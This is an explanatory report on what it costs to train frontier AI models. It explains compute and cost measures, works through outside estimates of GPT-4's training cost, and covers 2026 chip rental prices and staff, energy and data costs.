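# The Rising Cost of Training Frontier AI Models

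## What a training run is and what its cost can mean

The cost of training an AI model is the money a developer spends to produce it, mostly on specialized computer chips and the researchers who use them. Most writing on the subject concerns frontier models, which some authors define as the most capable models at the time of their release and others as the models trained with the most computing. Published figures for a single model can differ by a factor of ten or more even when the arithmetic is correct, because one author may count only the computing for the final training run while another counts the price of all the hardware it ran on.

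### How developers make a model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn one text into another. Training sets those numbers. It begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every point the model predicts the next token. The training program measures the error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the correct token more likely. The average error, called the loss, falls as training continues. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

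A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further in stages collectively called post-training. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants.

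Post-training used to be a small share of the cost of training a model. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of the computing used in training, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing. Training models to reason step by step, and using one model to generate synthetic data for training another, can now also take significant amounts of computing. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on the international scientific assessment of that name, reports that improvements increasingly come from post-training.

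The final training run is the run, or series of runs, that produces the version a developer releases. It excludes the experiments that prepare for it, which Epoch AI calls "derisking runs". A developer's R&D compute consists of final runs, experiments, synthetic data generation, failed attempts and unreleased models. Inference, which means running the finished model, mostly to answer users, takes additional compute. Developers can improve a model's answers by using more compute for either training or inference. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* likens more training to sharper intuition and more inference to more methodical thought.

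### Chips, chip-hours and FLOP

Developers train models on AI chips, which include graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, and alternatives such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). These chips perform many simple calculations at once. A large run needs thousands of them working on the same model, so developers mount them in servers and connect the servers with a fast network to form a cluster. Epoch AI notes in the guide to its dataset of GPU clusters that a cluster can be used for training, inference and other heavy computing. It therefore still has value when a training run ends.

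Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), a podcast interview with Epoch AI's director, defines a FLOP as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a model's final training run. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the two units are easy to confuse in print.

Take an invented cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP per second, and a final training run of 100 days. One chip working for one hour is a chip-hour, so the run takes 10,000 × 2,400, or 24 million, chip-hours. No large run reaches peak speed, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilization, and Epoch AI puts it at around 30 to 50 percent for large runs.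 At 40 percent, the total is:

24 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If engineers raised utilization to 50 percent, the cluster would finish the same work in 80 days and the developer would pay for 4.8 million fewer chip-hours. Epoch AI reverses the calculation to estimate a model's training cost. It divides the model's FLOP by peak speed and utilization to get chip-hours, then multiplies by an hourly price.

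### Four costs of the same run

The measures in the table follow *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), and the ratios in the invented run come from that paper's data.

| Measure | What it counts | Invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | Value the hardware loses during the final training run, plus energy | $40 million |
| Cloud-price cost | Chip-hours of the final training run at a market rental price | $84 million |
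| Acquisition cost | Purchase price of all the hardware the run used | $600 million |
| Development cost | Amortized cost of all computing for the model, experiments included, plus research staff | $120 million |

Suppose that each chip costs $30,000 and that its share of the server and network doubles this to $60,000, so that the whole cluster costs $600 million. The developer still owns the cluster after the run, so charging the full sum to one model would make little sense. Amortized cost includes only the value that the hardware loses during the run. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work per dollar. Breakdowns matter much less, because manufacturers replace faulty parts under warranty. Cottier and colleagues estimate that hardware keeps about 72 percent of its value after a year. If the run starts a year after the purchase, the cluster is worth about $432 million on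 the first day and loses about 8.5 percent of that, or $36.5 million, over the next 100 days. Energy averages 9 percent of the combined cost in their data, which brings the total to about $40 million. This figure is the starting point for judging whether a model earns back what its training used up.

A developer without a cluster has to rent one. Cloud companies charge a flat rate per chip-hour that already covers energy and networking, as Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) explain in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a shorter account of the same research. At $3.50 per chip-hour, the rental bill for the invented run is $84 million. For real models, cloud-price estimates were about twice as high as amortized ones. They overstate the cost to a developer that owns its hardware or has a private deal with a cloud company. Ordinary customers can also pay less than the advertised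 rate. When Cottier and colleagues asked providers for quotes, they found that prices were negotiable and could be far below the public ones.

A newcomer can use acquisition cost to see how much capital somebody must put up before training can start. It falls under capital expenditure, a company's spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers. Cottier and colleagues found it to be ten to a hundred times the amortized cost, and in the invented case it is fifteen times. The ratio depends heavily on how long the run lasts. If the developer had used 20,000 chips for 50 days, the chip-hours would have stayed at 24 million and the amortized and cloud-price costs would hardly have changed, but the acquisition cost would have doubled to $1.2 billion.

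All three figures omit the research that made the final run possible. Development cost includes the experiments, failed attempts and evaluations, and the pay of researchers and engineers. Cottier and colleagues estimate, based on evidence from a handful of projects, that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. With a factor of 2, computing for the invented model costs $80 million. In the four real models they examined closely, staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development cost, counting company shares as pay. Adding $40 million for staff, one third of the total and so within that range, brings the development cost to $120 million. This measure is the most complete of the four but probably the least certain, since an outsider has to guess how much time each contributor spent on the model and what that person earned. It still leaves out the purchase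 of training data and the data center around the cluster.

### What more compute buys

Developers pay for larger runs because models trained on more compute perform better, and the improvement is fairly predictable, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. For pretraining, researchers usually describe the relation with a power law, under which each doubling of compute lowers the loss by about the same percentage. If that figure were 5 percent, ten doublings would multiply the compute by about 1,000 and lower the loss by 40 percent. Returns diminish steeply, but a developer can fit the curve on small, cheap runs and judge in advance how well an expensive one will perform. Kaplan recommends loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the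 loss measurements that OpenAI published in November 2026 as evidence that the gains from pretraining have not run out.

Reinforcement learning seems to follow a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tracked how often models solved 1,000 problems held back from training, and found an S-shaped relation between the success rate and the logarithm of compute. Gains are slow at first, then rapid, and then they level off at a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the ceiling usually lies far beyond the compute that most researchers can afford, and that a simpler formula works below it:

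R(C) = R₀ + B × log(C / C₀)

Here R is the model's score after training with compute C, R₀ is its score at a reference amount C₀, and B is the slope. Each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, so each further point takes more compute than the last. In mathematics, extrapolations were highly reliable up to twice the compute, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. A company planning a reinforcement learning run ten times larger is therefore taking a bigger risk than the formula suggests.

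Charts of such results usually show compute on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line looks like steady progress even though each equal step to the right takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Forethought warns that many people have become excited about results like these because they misread them.

### Why the figures come from outsiders

Developers seldom publish what a model cost. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, with separate items for the compute of the final training run, the compute including research, and the cost of the model. Training compute was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The questions and the set of companies also changed between the two years, which may explain part of the fall, but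 some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

Competition explains some of this. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's loss measurements show rivals more clearly where the company stands, and says that deciding to publish them took some thought. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world cannot see inside AI labs, and proposes that the labs report how they divide their compute.

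Outside researchers must estimate costs from hardware prices, rental rates and whatever developers or journalists have revealed about chips and dates. Cottier and colleagues could check their method against independently known costs for only two models. They consider their estimates of acquisition cost accurate to within a factor of two for models trained on GPUs and a factor of four for models trained on TPUs, which have no purchase price because Google does not sell them. Their estimates of amortized cost are less certain, with a likely error of up to a factor of three or four for GPUs and five for TPUs.

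## GPT-4: how outsiders estimate the cost of one training run

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and has never published the cost of training it. Outsiders' estimates range from $40 million to $800 million, depending largely on which costs they include. Cottier and colleagues, whose formulas this section follows, found that GPT-4 was the most expensive publicly announced training run up to the end of 2023.

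### What OpenAI disclosed and what leaked

In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for giving "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", in a passage that Thompson (2023) reproduces. Fortune (2023) interviewed several researchers who helped build GPT-4 but could not learn how many chips they had used. OpenAI did disclose that it spent eight months on safety work before the launch, so training ended in about August 2022.

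Nearly everything else comes from a leak. In July 2023 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis sold its subscribers a report based on many unnamed sources, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). Its details soon appeared on Twitter, and Thompson archived them. According to the archived text, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 percent utilization, for a total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

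The leaked numbers are consistent with each other. Running 25,000 A100 chips for 95 days takes 57 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at 34 percent utilization the total is 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The leaked model design gives the same total. GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 280 billion of 1.8 trillion. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, and 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion tokens is also 2.2 × 10²⁵. A careful forger could have made the numbers agree, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the leak is genuine.

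In March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave some outside support by telling an audience that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters (AIwire, 2024). Nvidia made the chips, so Huang was in a position to know, but his remark does not confirm how many chips OpenAI used or for how long. *A Really Big Computer*, by the programmer George Hotz (geohot, 2023), gives the same chip count and about 90 days, but its total of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would require almost 50 percent utilization. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and marks the figure as low-precision.

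The table sorts the inputs for the calculation. The last two values are assumed round numbers, and most of the other estimates come from Cottier and colleagues.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | August 2022 | Disclosed |
| Chips | 25,000 A100s | Leaked |
| Duration | 90–100 days | Leaked |
| Price of one A100 | $15,000 (2020) | Public price; the buyer's actual price is unknown |
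| Markup for the server | × 1.66 | Estimated from Nvidia's server prices |
| Markup for the network | × 1.23 | Estimated from an Nvidia reference design |
| Loss of value | 0.14 orders of magnitude a year | Assumed from the trend in chip performance per dollar |
| Average power draw | 75% of the maximum | Estimated |
| Data center overhead | × 1.1 | Estimated from other companies' data centers |
| Maximum power per chip, with its share of the server | 0.8 kW | Assumed |
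| Electricity | $0.08 per kWh | Assumed |

### From chips to dollars

Acquisition cost is the easiest to estimate. With both markups, one installed A100 costs $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23, or about $30,600, and 25,000 of them cost $766 million. *The Rising Cost of Training Frontier AI Models* reports $800 million.

Amortized cost starts from what the hardware was still worth when training began:

Start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the hardware became available)

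An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a loss of 0.14 orders of magnitude means that the value shrinks by a factor of 1.38 each year. Nvidia launched the A100 in May 2020. Cottier and colleagues allow 90 days for delivery, and a run that ended in August 2022 after 95 days must have begun around May of that year. The hardware was then about 1.75 years old, and the $30,600 had fallen to about $17,400. The value that the run used up is:

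Amortized hardware cost = start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

Dividing 57 million chip-hours by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, gives about 6,500 chip-years. The last two factors multiply to 0.32, the share of its value that a chip would lose in a year if it kept losing value at its initial rate. This straight-line approximation slightly overstates the loss, since the exact formula gives 0.28 for a full year, but the difference is negligible for a three-month run. It also lets an estimator work from chip-hours without knowing the number of chips or the duration. The result for GPT-4 is $36.5 million.

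Energy comes on top:

Energy cost = electricity price × maximum power per chip × average share of that power × data center overhead × chip-hours

With the inputs in the table, this is 0.08 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.1 × 57 million, or $3 million. The total of $39.5 million is consistent with the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues published.

Renting is simpler to price:

Cloud-price cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

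The hard part is choosing a price per chip-hour. Cottier and colleagues matched each model with its developer's most likely cloud provider, which for OpenAI was Microsoft. They used the rate for a three-year commitment, even for short runs, because it came closest to the quotes they had obtained. Stanford University's 2024 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, used Epoch AI's cloud-price estimates. A chart on the data site Voronoi gives the Index's figure for GPT-4 as $78 million, which implies about $1.37 per chip-hour. The leaked report assumed $1 per chip-hour and arrived at $63 million, slightly more than its own chip count and duration imply. Press coverage, such as The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), repeated that figure as the cost of training GPT-4 without mentioning the assumed price.

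The AI Index figure is almost exactly twice the amortized one, in line with the average ratio across models. A cloud company also has to make a profit and recover the cost of its buildings, staff and idle hours.

### What Altman's "more than" could mean

At an event at MIT, someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million. In a much-quoted reply, he said it had cost more. He did not elaborate, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, and Fortune (2024) later called the answer vague.

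Altman's remark is consistent with an amortized cost of $40 million, because he may have been counting more than the final run. Using their central ratio of 2.2 to account for experiments, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the amortized hardware for GPT-4's whole development cost $90 million. Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of development cost in the four models they studied, so the total, including staff and energy, would be between $140 million and $190 million. "More than" $100 million would fit that total, but it would also fit the final run alone if OpenAI's chips had cost more than $1.75 an hour to rent, so the remark doesn't establish which measure is right.

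*Report on Frontier Model Training* starts from company spending and reaches a much higher estimate, putting the total cost of GPT-4 at half a billion dollars. It bases this mainly on leaks indicating that OpenAI spent over $400 million on computing and data in 2022. It also cites Anthropic's reported statement to investors that training its next model would cost $1 billion, for an amount of compute similar to GPT-4's. An estimate based on spending includes failed runs and purchases that a count of chips would miss. But OpenAI's spending in 2022 also paid for other models, unrelated research and serving customers, and companies raising money have reasons to name a large sum. Half a billion dollars is therefore better read as an upper estimate of GPT-4's development cost than as the cost of its training run.

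| What the figure counts | Estimate for GPT-4 | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortized hardware and energy | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Final run, rented at an assumed $1 per chip-hour | $63 million | Patel and Wong |
| Final run, rented at market prices | $78 million | 2024 AI Index |
| All compute for development, amortized hardware only | $90 million | Cottier and colleagues |
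| Not specified | More than $100 million | Altman |
| Total cost, inferred from company spending and fundraising | $500 million | *Report on Frontier Model Training* |
| Purchase of all hardware used in the final run | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues |

### Converting FLOP into dollars

For most models nobody has leaked a chip count, and an estimator has to start from FLOP. The conversion takes one line:

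Cloud-price cost = price per chip-hour × FLOP ÷ (3,600 × peak speed × utilization)

GPT-4's run is small by current standards. In December 2025 one Microsoft data center in Atlanta could already do 23 runs of that size every month, as Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times as large, makes a better example. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, has a peak speed of just under 10¹⁵ FLOP per second when it calculates with 16-bit numbers, long the usual format for training. At 40 percent utilization it delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. Then:

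10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million.

By the same conversion, GPT-4's 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 15 million chip-hours on newer H100 chips at 40 percent utilization. At $2 an hour, the run would cost $30 million, less than half the leaked $63 million. The leaked report gives $21.5 million for a repeat on H100s, but that figure requires each chip to reach about 55 percent of its 16-bit peak, more than large runs usually achieve.

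By late 2026, $2 an hour was too low an estimate for renting an H100. One-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed rentals was $2.74 and the median advertised rate was $3.53. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $2.95 for the H100, $6.88 for the H200 and $9.52 for the B200, which is from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. The table applies these prices to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

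| Chip and number format | Utilization | Chip-hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 69 million | $2.00 | $139 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 69 million | $2.35 | $163 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 69 million | $2.95 | $205 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 30% | 93 million | $2.95 | $273 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 50% | 56 million | $2.95 | $164 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 35% | 40 million | $2.95 | $117 million |
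| H200, 16-bit | 40% | 69 million | $6.88 | $478 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 40% | 31 million | $9.52 | $294 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 40% | 31 million | $3.68 | $114 million |

Utilization depends partly on the size of the run. The Decoder reported that in Epoch AI's simulator, efficiency on the same hardware tends to fall as models grow, though the drop starts at larger sizes on H100s than on older chips. According to the leaked report, part of GPT-4's low utilization also came from failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model.

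Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 makes them less precise but doubles the H100's peak speed. The actual saving is smaller, because moving data between chips does not speed up as much and developers keep the most sensitive calculations in a longer format. The lower utilization in the table accounts for the slower data movement, but the $117 million estimate is optimistic because it is based on using 8-bit numbers for the whole run.

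Advertised chip speeds can mislead estimators. NVIDIA's *GTC Wrap-Up* advertises 720 petaflops of training performance for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second per chip. That speed assumes 8-bit numbers and a technique that skips zeros, which ordinary training seldom uses. The chips reach about a quarter of that speed in 16-bit arithmetic without skipping zeros, so anyone who divides by the advertised speed will underestimate the cost of a 16-bit run by a factor of about four.

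Rental prices follow arithmetic speed only loosely, as the H200 and B200 rows show. An H200 calculates no faster than an H100 but has more memory, which helps in serving large models to users, and in November 2026 customers paid more than twice as much for it as for an H100. Reported B200 prices vary widely. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows a price of $3.68 in 2026, while AIMultiple found a median on-demand price of $7.99 in November. For the same 16-bit work, a B200 is much cheaper than an H100 at $3.68 but more expensive at $9.52. An estimator who knows a model's FLOP exactly can therefore still be wrong about its cost by a factor of two or three.

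### Prices that nobody publishes

SemiAnalysis warns against relying on posted prices at all, because most rentals run under private contracts of six months or more and posted rates often lag the contract market. Large buyers also get hardware discounts. SemiAnalysis believes that OpenAI saved about 30 percent on its Nvidia chips simply because it could have switched to Google's TPUs. That claim concerns a period after GPT-4's training, but the same discount on GPT-4's cluster would cut the acquisition cost from $800 million to $560 million and reduce the amortized hardware cost in proportion.

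TPUs had no purchase price, so Cottier and colleagues made a low and a high estimate of their value. For the low estimate, they took the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia H100 system and scaled it to the TPU's performance and release date. This leaves out Google's spending on design and the expense of making chips in smaller numbers. For the high estimate, they calculated what a GPU of equal performance would have sold for, a price that includes Nvidia's profit. For the TPU v4, released in 2021, the estimates were $2,203 and $12,119 per chip. They used the geometric mean (the square root of the product), $5,176.

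The geometric mean is a sensible compromise when two estimates differ by a factor of five, but no evidence favors it over either end of the range. Cottier and colleagues estimate the amortized cost of Gemini Ultra, a large 2023 Google model that ran on TPUs, at $30 million. That figure would be about half as large with the low chip price and about twice as large with the high one, so comparisons between Google's models and GPT-4 are weak.

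Actual sales have begun to provide better evidence of TPU prices. Google Cloud first booked revenue from sales of TPU systems in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes. Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* describes a deal in which Anthropic buys about 400,000 seventh-generation chips for roughly $10 billion, or $25,000 each. This price cannot simply replace the old estimate, because the chips are several times faster than the TPU v4 and the price may include the equipment around them. It is also the price for an outside buyer, whereas for chips that Google keeps, Epoch AI counts what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom, which helps design and produce them. A run on identical TPUs can therefore cost Google much less than it costs Anthropic.

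### How much the errors matter

Cottier and colleagues simulated how uncertainty in each input affects the cost estimate. The inputs that mattered most were the run's chip-hours, which they consider accurate to within a factor of three, and the price of a GPU, accurate to within a factor of two. The rate at which hardware loses value mattered less than one might expect, because hardware that loses value quickly is already worth less when training starts. Lowering the rate from 0.14 to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year reduced the estimates by 15 percent on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10 percent.

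The rental market of 2026 also casts doubt on the assumption. At 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, a chip should lose about half its value in two years and more than 60 percent in three. But SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the same rates they had signed two to three years earlier. If chips kept their full value, the amortized cost of a run would fall to little more than the electricity bill, even though the owner could have rented them out for a large sum. In a shortage, the cloud price better reflects what a developer gives up by training a model.

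Researchers have been able to check these methods against known costs only for training runs much smaller than GPT-4's. Meta's training log for OPT-175B, a 2022 language model, records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues' cloud-price method gives $1.5 million and their amortized method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, which an international group of researchers trained with a €3 million grant, they had to guess how much of the grant went to the final run. They put it at about $1.2 million, based on the run's share of the project's energy use. That figure falls between their amortized estimate of $0.8 to $0.9 million and their cloud-price estimate of $2 million. Both methods therefore come within a factor of three for runs costing one to two million dollars.

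### Guessing compute from test scores

When a developer discloses neither chips nor FLOP, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from a model's scores on standard tests. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve showing how scores rise with compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute that matches the new model's score on each curve and takes the median. To check the method, Epoch AI hid the compute of known models and tried to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the actual figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

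An error of this size carries over in full to the dollar estimate. The method also tends to overestimate the training compute of newer models, since developers learn to get higher scores from the same compute. Epoch AI does not use it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which gain part of their score from working through a problem at length during inference.

Some published compute figures were calculated from dollar figures. Epoch AI estimated the compute of the French model Mistral Large by dividing its known cost by a rental price. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it used comments that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Anyone who converts these estimates back into dollars is reusing the company's own cost statement and adding a second price assumption.

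### Pricing reinforcement learning

The conversion from FLOP also works poorly for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of the time generating attempts at a task. During pretraining, a chip processes many tokens each time it loads parameters from memory. Generating text is slower because the model produces one token at a time, and the chip must reload the parameters for each one. Patel and Wong calculated that eight H100s running a trillion-parameter model for a single user, at 20 tokens per second, would use less than 5 percent of their peak speed. Reinforcement learning can do better by generating thousands of attempts at once, so that each load of the parameters serves all of them, but its utilization is probably still well below that of pretraining.

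Suppose a developer spends 10²⁶ FLOP on pretraining at 40 percent utilization and another 10²⁵ FLOP on generating attempts at 10 percent utilization. On H100s, pretraining takes 69 million chip-hours and generation takes 28 million. Generation therefore adds 10 percent to the FLOP but 40 percent to the cost, or $82 million at the November 2026 price. Programs that score the attempts, for instance by running code the model has written, may also need ordinary processors, which a count of AI chips leaves out.

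It is better to estimate from the number of chips and days when there is evidence for them. Epoch AI did this for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, because it knew more about the cluster than about the FLOP. It assumed that training used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. That gives a range of 86 million to 396 million chip-hours, although the true value is unlikely to be at either extreme.

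## GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra: what the money buys

AI chips account for less than half the cost of a final training run. Cottier and colleagues split the amortized cost of frontier models (those among the ten most compute-intensive at their release) into four parts. The right-hand column of the table splits GPT-4's $40 million the same way, using the prices and markups from the previous section.

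| Part | Average share across frontier models | GPT-4's final run |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 44% | $18 million |
| Rest of the server, such as ordinary processors and memory | 29% | $12 million |
| Network between servers | 17% | $7 million |
| Energy | 9% | $3 million |

The first three shares come mostly from assumptions. Cottier and colleagues could compare the price of a single chip with that of a complete server for only three Nvidia products, whose servers cost 1.54 to 1.69 times as much as the chips in them. They applied the average, 1.64, to all other chips and assumed that the network made up 19 percent of every cluster's price. With energy at 9 percent, these assumptions put chips at 45 percent, other server parts at 29 percent and the network at 17 percent. A separate cost breakdown of Nvidia's H100 server implies a ratio of about 1.4, which would raise the chips' share to 53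 percent.

Much of the hardware spending also goes to the supplier's margin. Cottier and colleagues estimate that an H100 server costs about $8,665 per GPU to manufacture. By their figures, the older A100 sold for roughly $24,900, including its share of the server. The difference has to cover chip design and software as well as profit.

### Experiments and staff

Cottier and colleagues estimated the development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, not just the cost of the final training run. GPT-3 was OpenAI's large model of 2020, and OPT-175B was Meta's attempt to replicate it.

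To account for experiments, "The Rising Cost of Training Frontier AI Models" multiplies the compute of the final training run by 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2. The range is based on four pieces of evidence. Training the smaller versions of GPT-3 took at least 14 percent as much compute as training the largest. BLOOM's developers used about 63 percent of their compute on smaller models, which implies a multiplier of 2.7. The OPT-175B team put its total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. One published estimate for Meta's AI infrastructure gave one unit of experimentation for every two of training, or a multiplier of 1.5. The upper end of the range is a judgment that a developer might need several large experiments first. More recent figures from OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai suggest that the whole range is now too low.

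Staff cost took more guesswork:

Staff cost = contributors × share of full-time work × yearly pay × years of development

Cottier and colleagues counted contributors using the author lists of the papers announcing the models: 25 for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra. They assigned each person a wide range of possible workloads. They estimated pay by averaging figures from two salary websites, one with data on Google's software engineers and the other on AI staff at many companies. They then drew thousands of random values from ranges like these and looked at the spread of the results.

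| Input | Range (90% interval) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Share of full-time work per contributor, except for Gemini Ultra | 5–80% | 20% |
| Base salary | $140,000–$160,000 | About $150,000 |
| Company shares per year | $35,000–$490,000 | About $130,000 |
| Taxes and benefits | 25–40% of base salary | About 32% |
| Total yearly pay | $210,000–$690,000 | $330,000 |

Staff account for an estimated 29 to 49 percent of development cost, computing hardware for 47 to 64 percent, and energy for 2 to 6 percent. Energy's share is smaller than in the final training run because the total now includes salaries. Without equity, staff cost falls to between a fifth and a third of the total, and hardware rises to 61 to 76 percent.

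The estimate of staff cost depends heavily on its inputs. At the median values, GPT-4's 284 contributors each worked 20 percent of full time, equivalent to 57 full-time workers, who would cost about $19 million a year. But if staff made up at least 29 percent of a development cost of at least $140 million, OpenAI spent at least $41 million on them. Reaching that figure requires either about two years of work at the median rate or considerable weight on the high ends of the ranges.

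Cottier and colleagues found that the staff share of costs changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the amortized hardware cost of development rose by a factor of about 22, from $4 million to $90 million. The number of contributors rose by a factor of only 11. Since the estimates use the same ranges of workloads and pay for both models, the share could have stayed steady only if GPT-4 also took longer to develop. Cottier and colleagues advise against extending the result to later models, and it seems too fragile to support a rule that staff costs keep pace with computing costs.

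Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, 49 percent, which is probably too high. One reason is that Google's TPUs cost Google less than GPUs would cost another developer, which raises the share of every other expense. With the higher of the two TPU price estimates, Gemini's hardware cost would about double and the staff share would fall to around a third. The other reason is that Gemini's author list is more than three times as long as GPT-4's. Cottier and colleagues set different workloads for different roles and assumed that the 428 people listed simply as "Contributors" gave a median of about 1 percent of their time, which they suspect is still too much. But at 1 percent, those 428 people add up to only about four full-time workers, so any large error must come from the 513 people in other roles.

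### A small bill for a scarce resource

Electricity is the cheapest of the main inputs, and a developer could afford to pay twice the normal price for it. Doing so would have added $3 million to the $40 million cost of GPT-4's final run. Getting enough power to one place at one time is harder. With the inputs used earlier, GPT-4's 25,000 chips needed about 22 megawatts of capacity. That requires a site with a suitable grid connection, and the developer may have to wait for permits and construction.

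A cluster like GPT-4's, bought for $766 million and left unused for a year, would lose about $210 million of its value at the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues assume. That is seventy times the energy cost of GPT-4's final training run.

Gemini Ultra needed the most power of any model in Cottier and colleagues' data, around 35 megawatts, and the power needed for frontier runs grew by a factor of 2.2 per year. In 2024 they projected that a single run would draw a gigawatt in 2028, though their shorter account gives 2029. The ten largest power plants in the United States have capacities of three to seven gigawatts. The researchers warned that regulatory and logistical hurdles could slow the growth of training runs, a risk that energy's 2 to 6 percent share of the cost does not reflect.

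### Buildings, interest and data

The development estimate omits the data center that houses the cluster, including its cooling and power equipment, and the people who maintain it. A company that rents chips pays for these in the hourly price, but one that owns its chips has to pay for them separately. The omission matters more as developers start to build their own data centers. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to do this as well as rent capacity.

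Cottier and colleagues also left out financing, the interest on money borrowed to buy hardware. When GPT-4's final run began, its cluster was still worth about $435 million by their method. At an assumed interest rate of 8 percent, tying up that much money for 95 days costs about $9 million, three times the cost of the energy. Even a company that pays from its own funds has a similar cost, because it could have invested the money elsewhere.

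Training data is the hardest omission to price because the contracts are mostly private. Developers took much of their early training text from the web without paying, but they also license archives from publishers and hire people to write example answers or grade a model's attempts. The costs could be large. If a developer bought 500,000 worked answers from specialists at a hypothetical $100 each, it would spend $50 million, more than the amortized cost of GPT-4's final run. Unlike chip-hours, though, the answers can be used again for the next model, so charging one model for all of them would repeat the mistake of charging it for the whole cluster.

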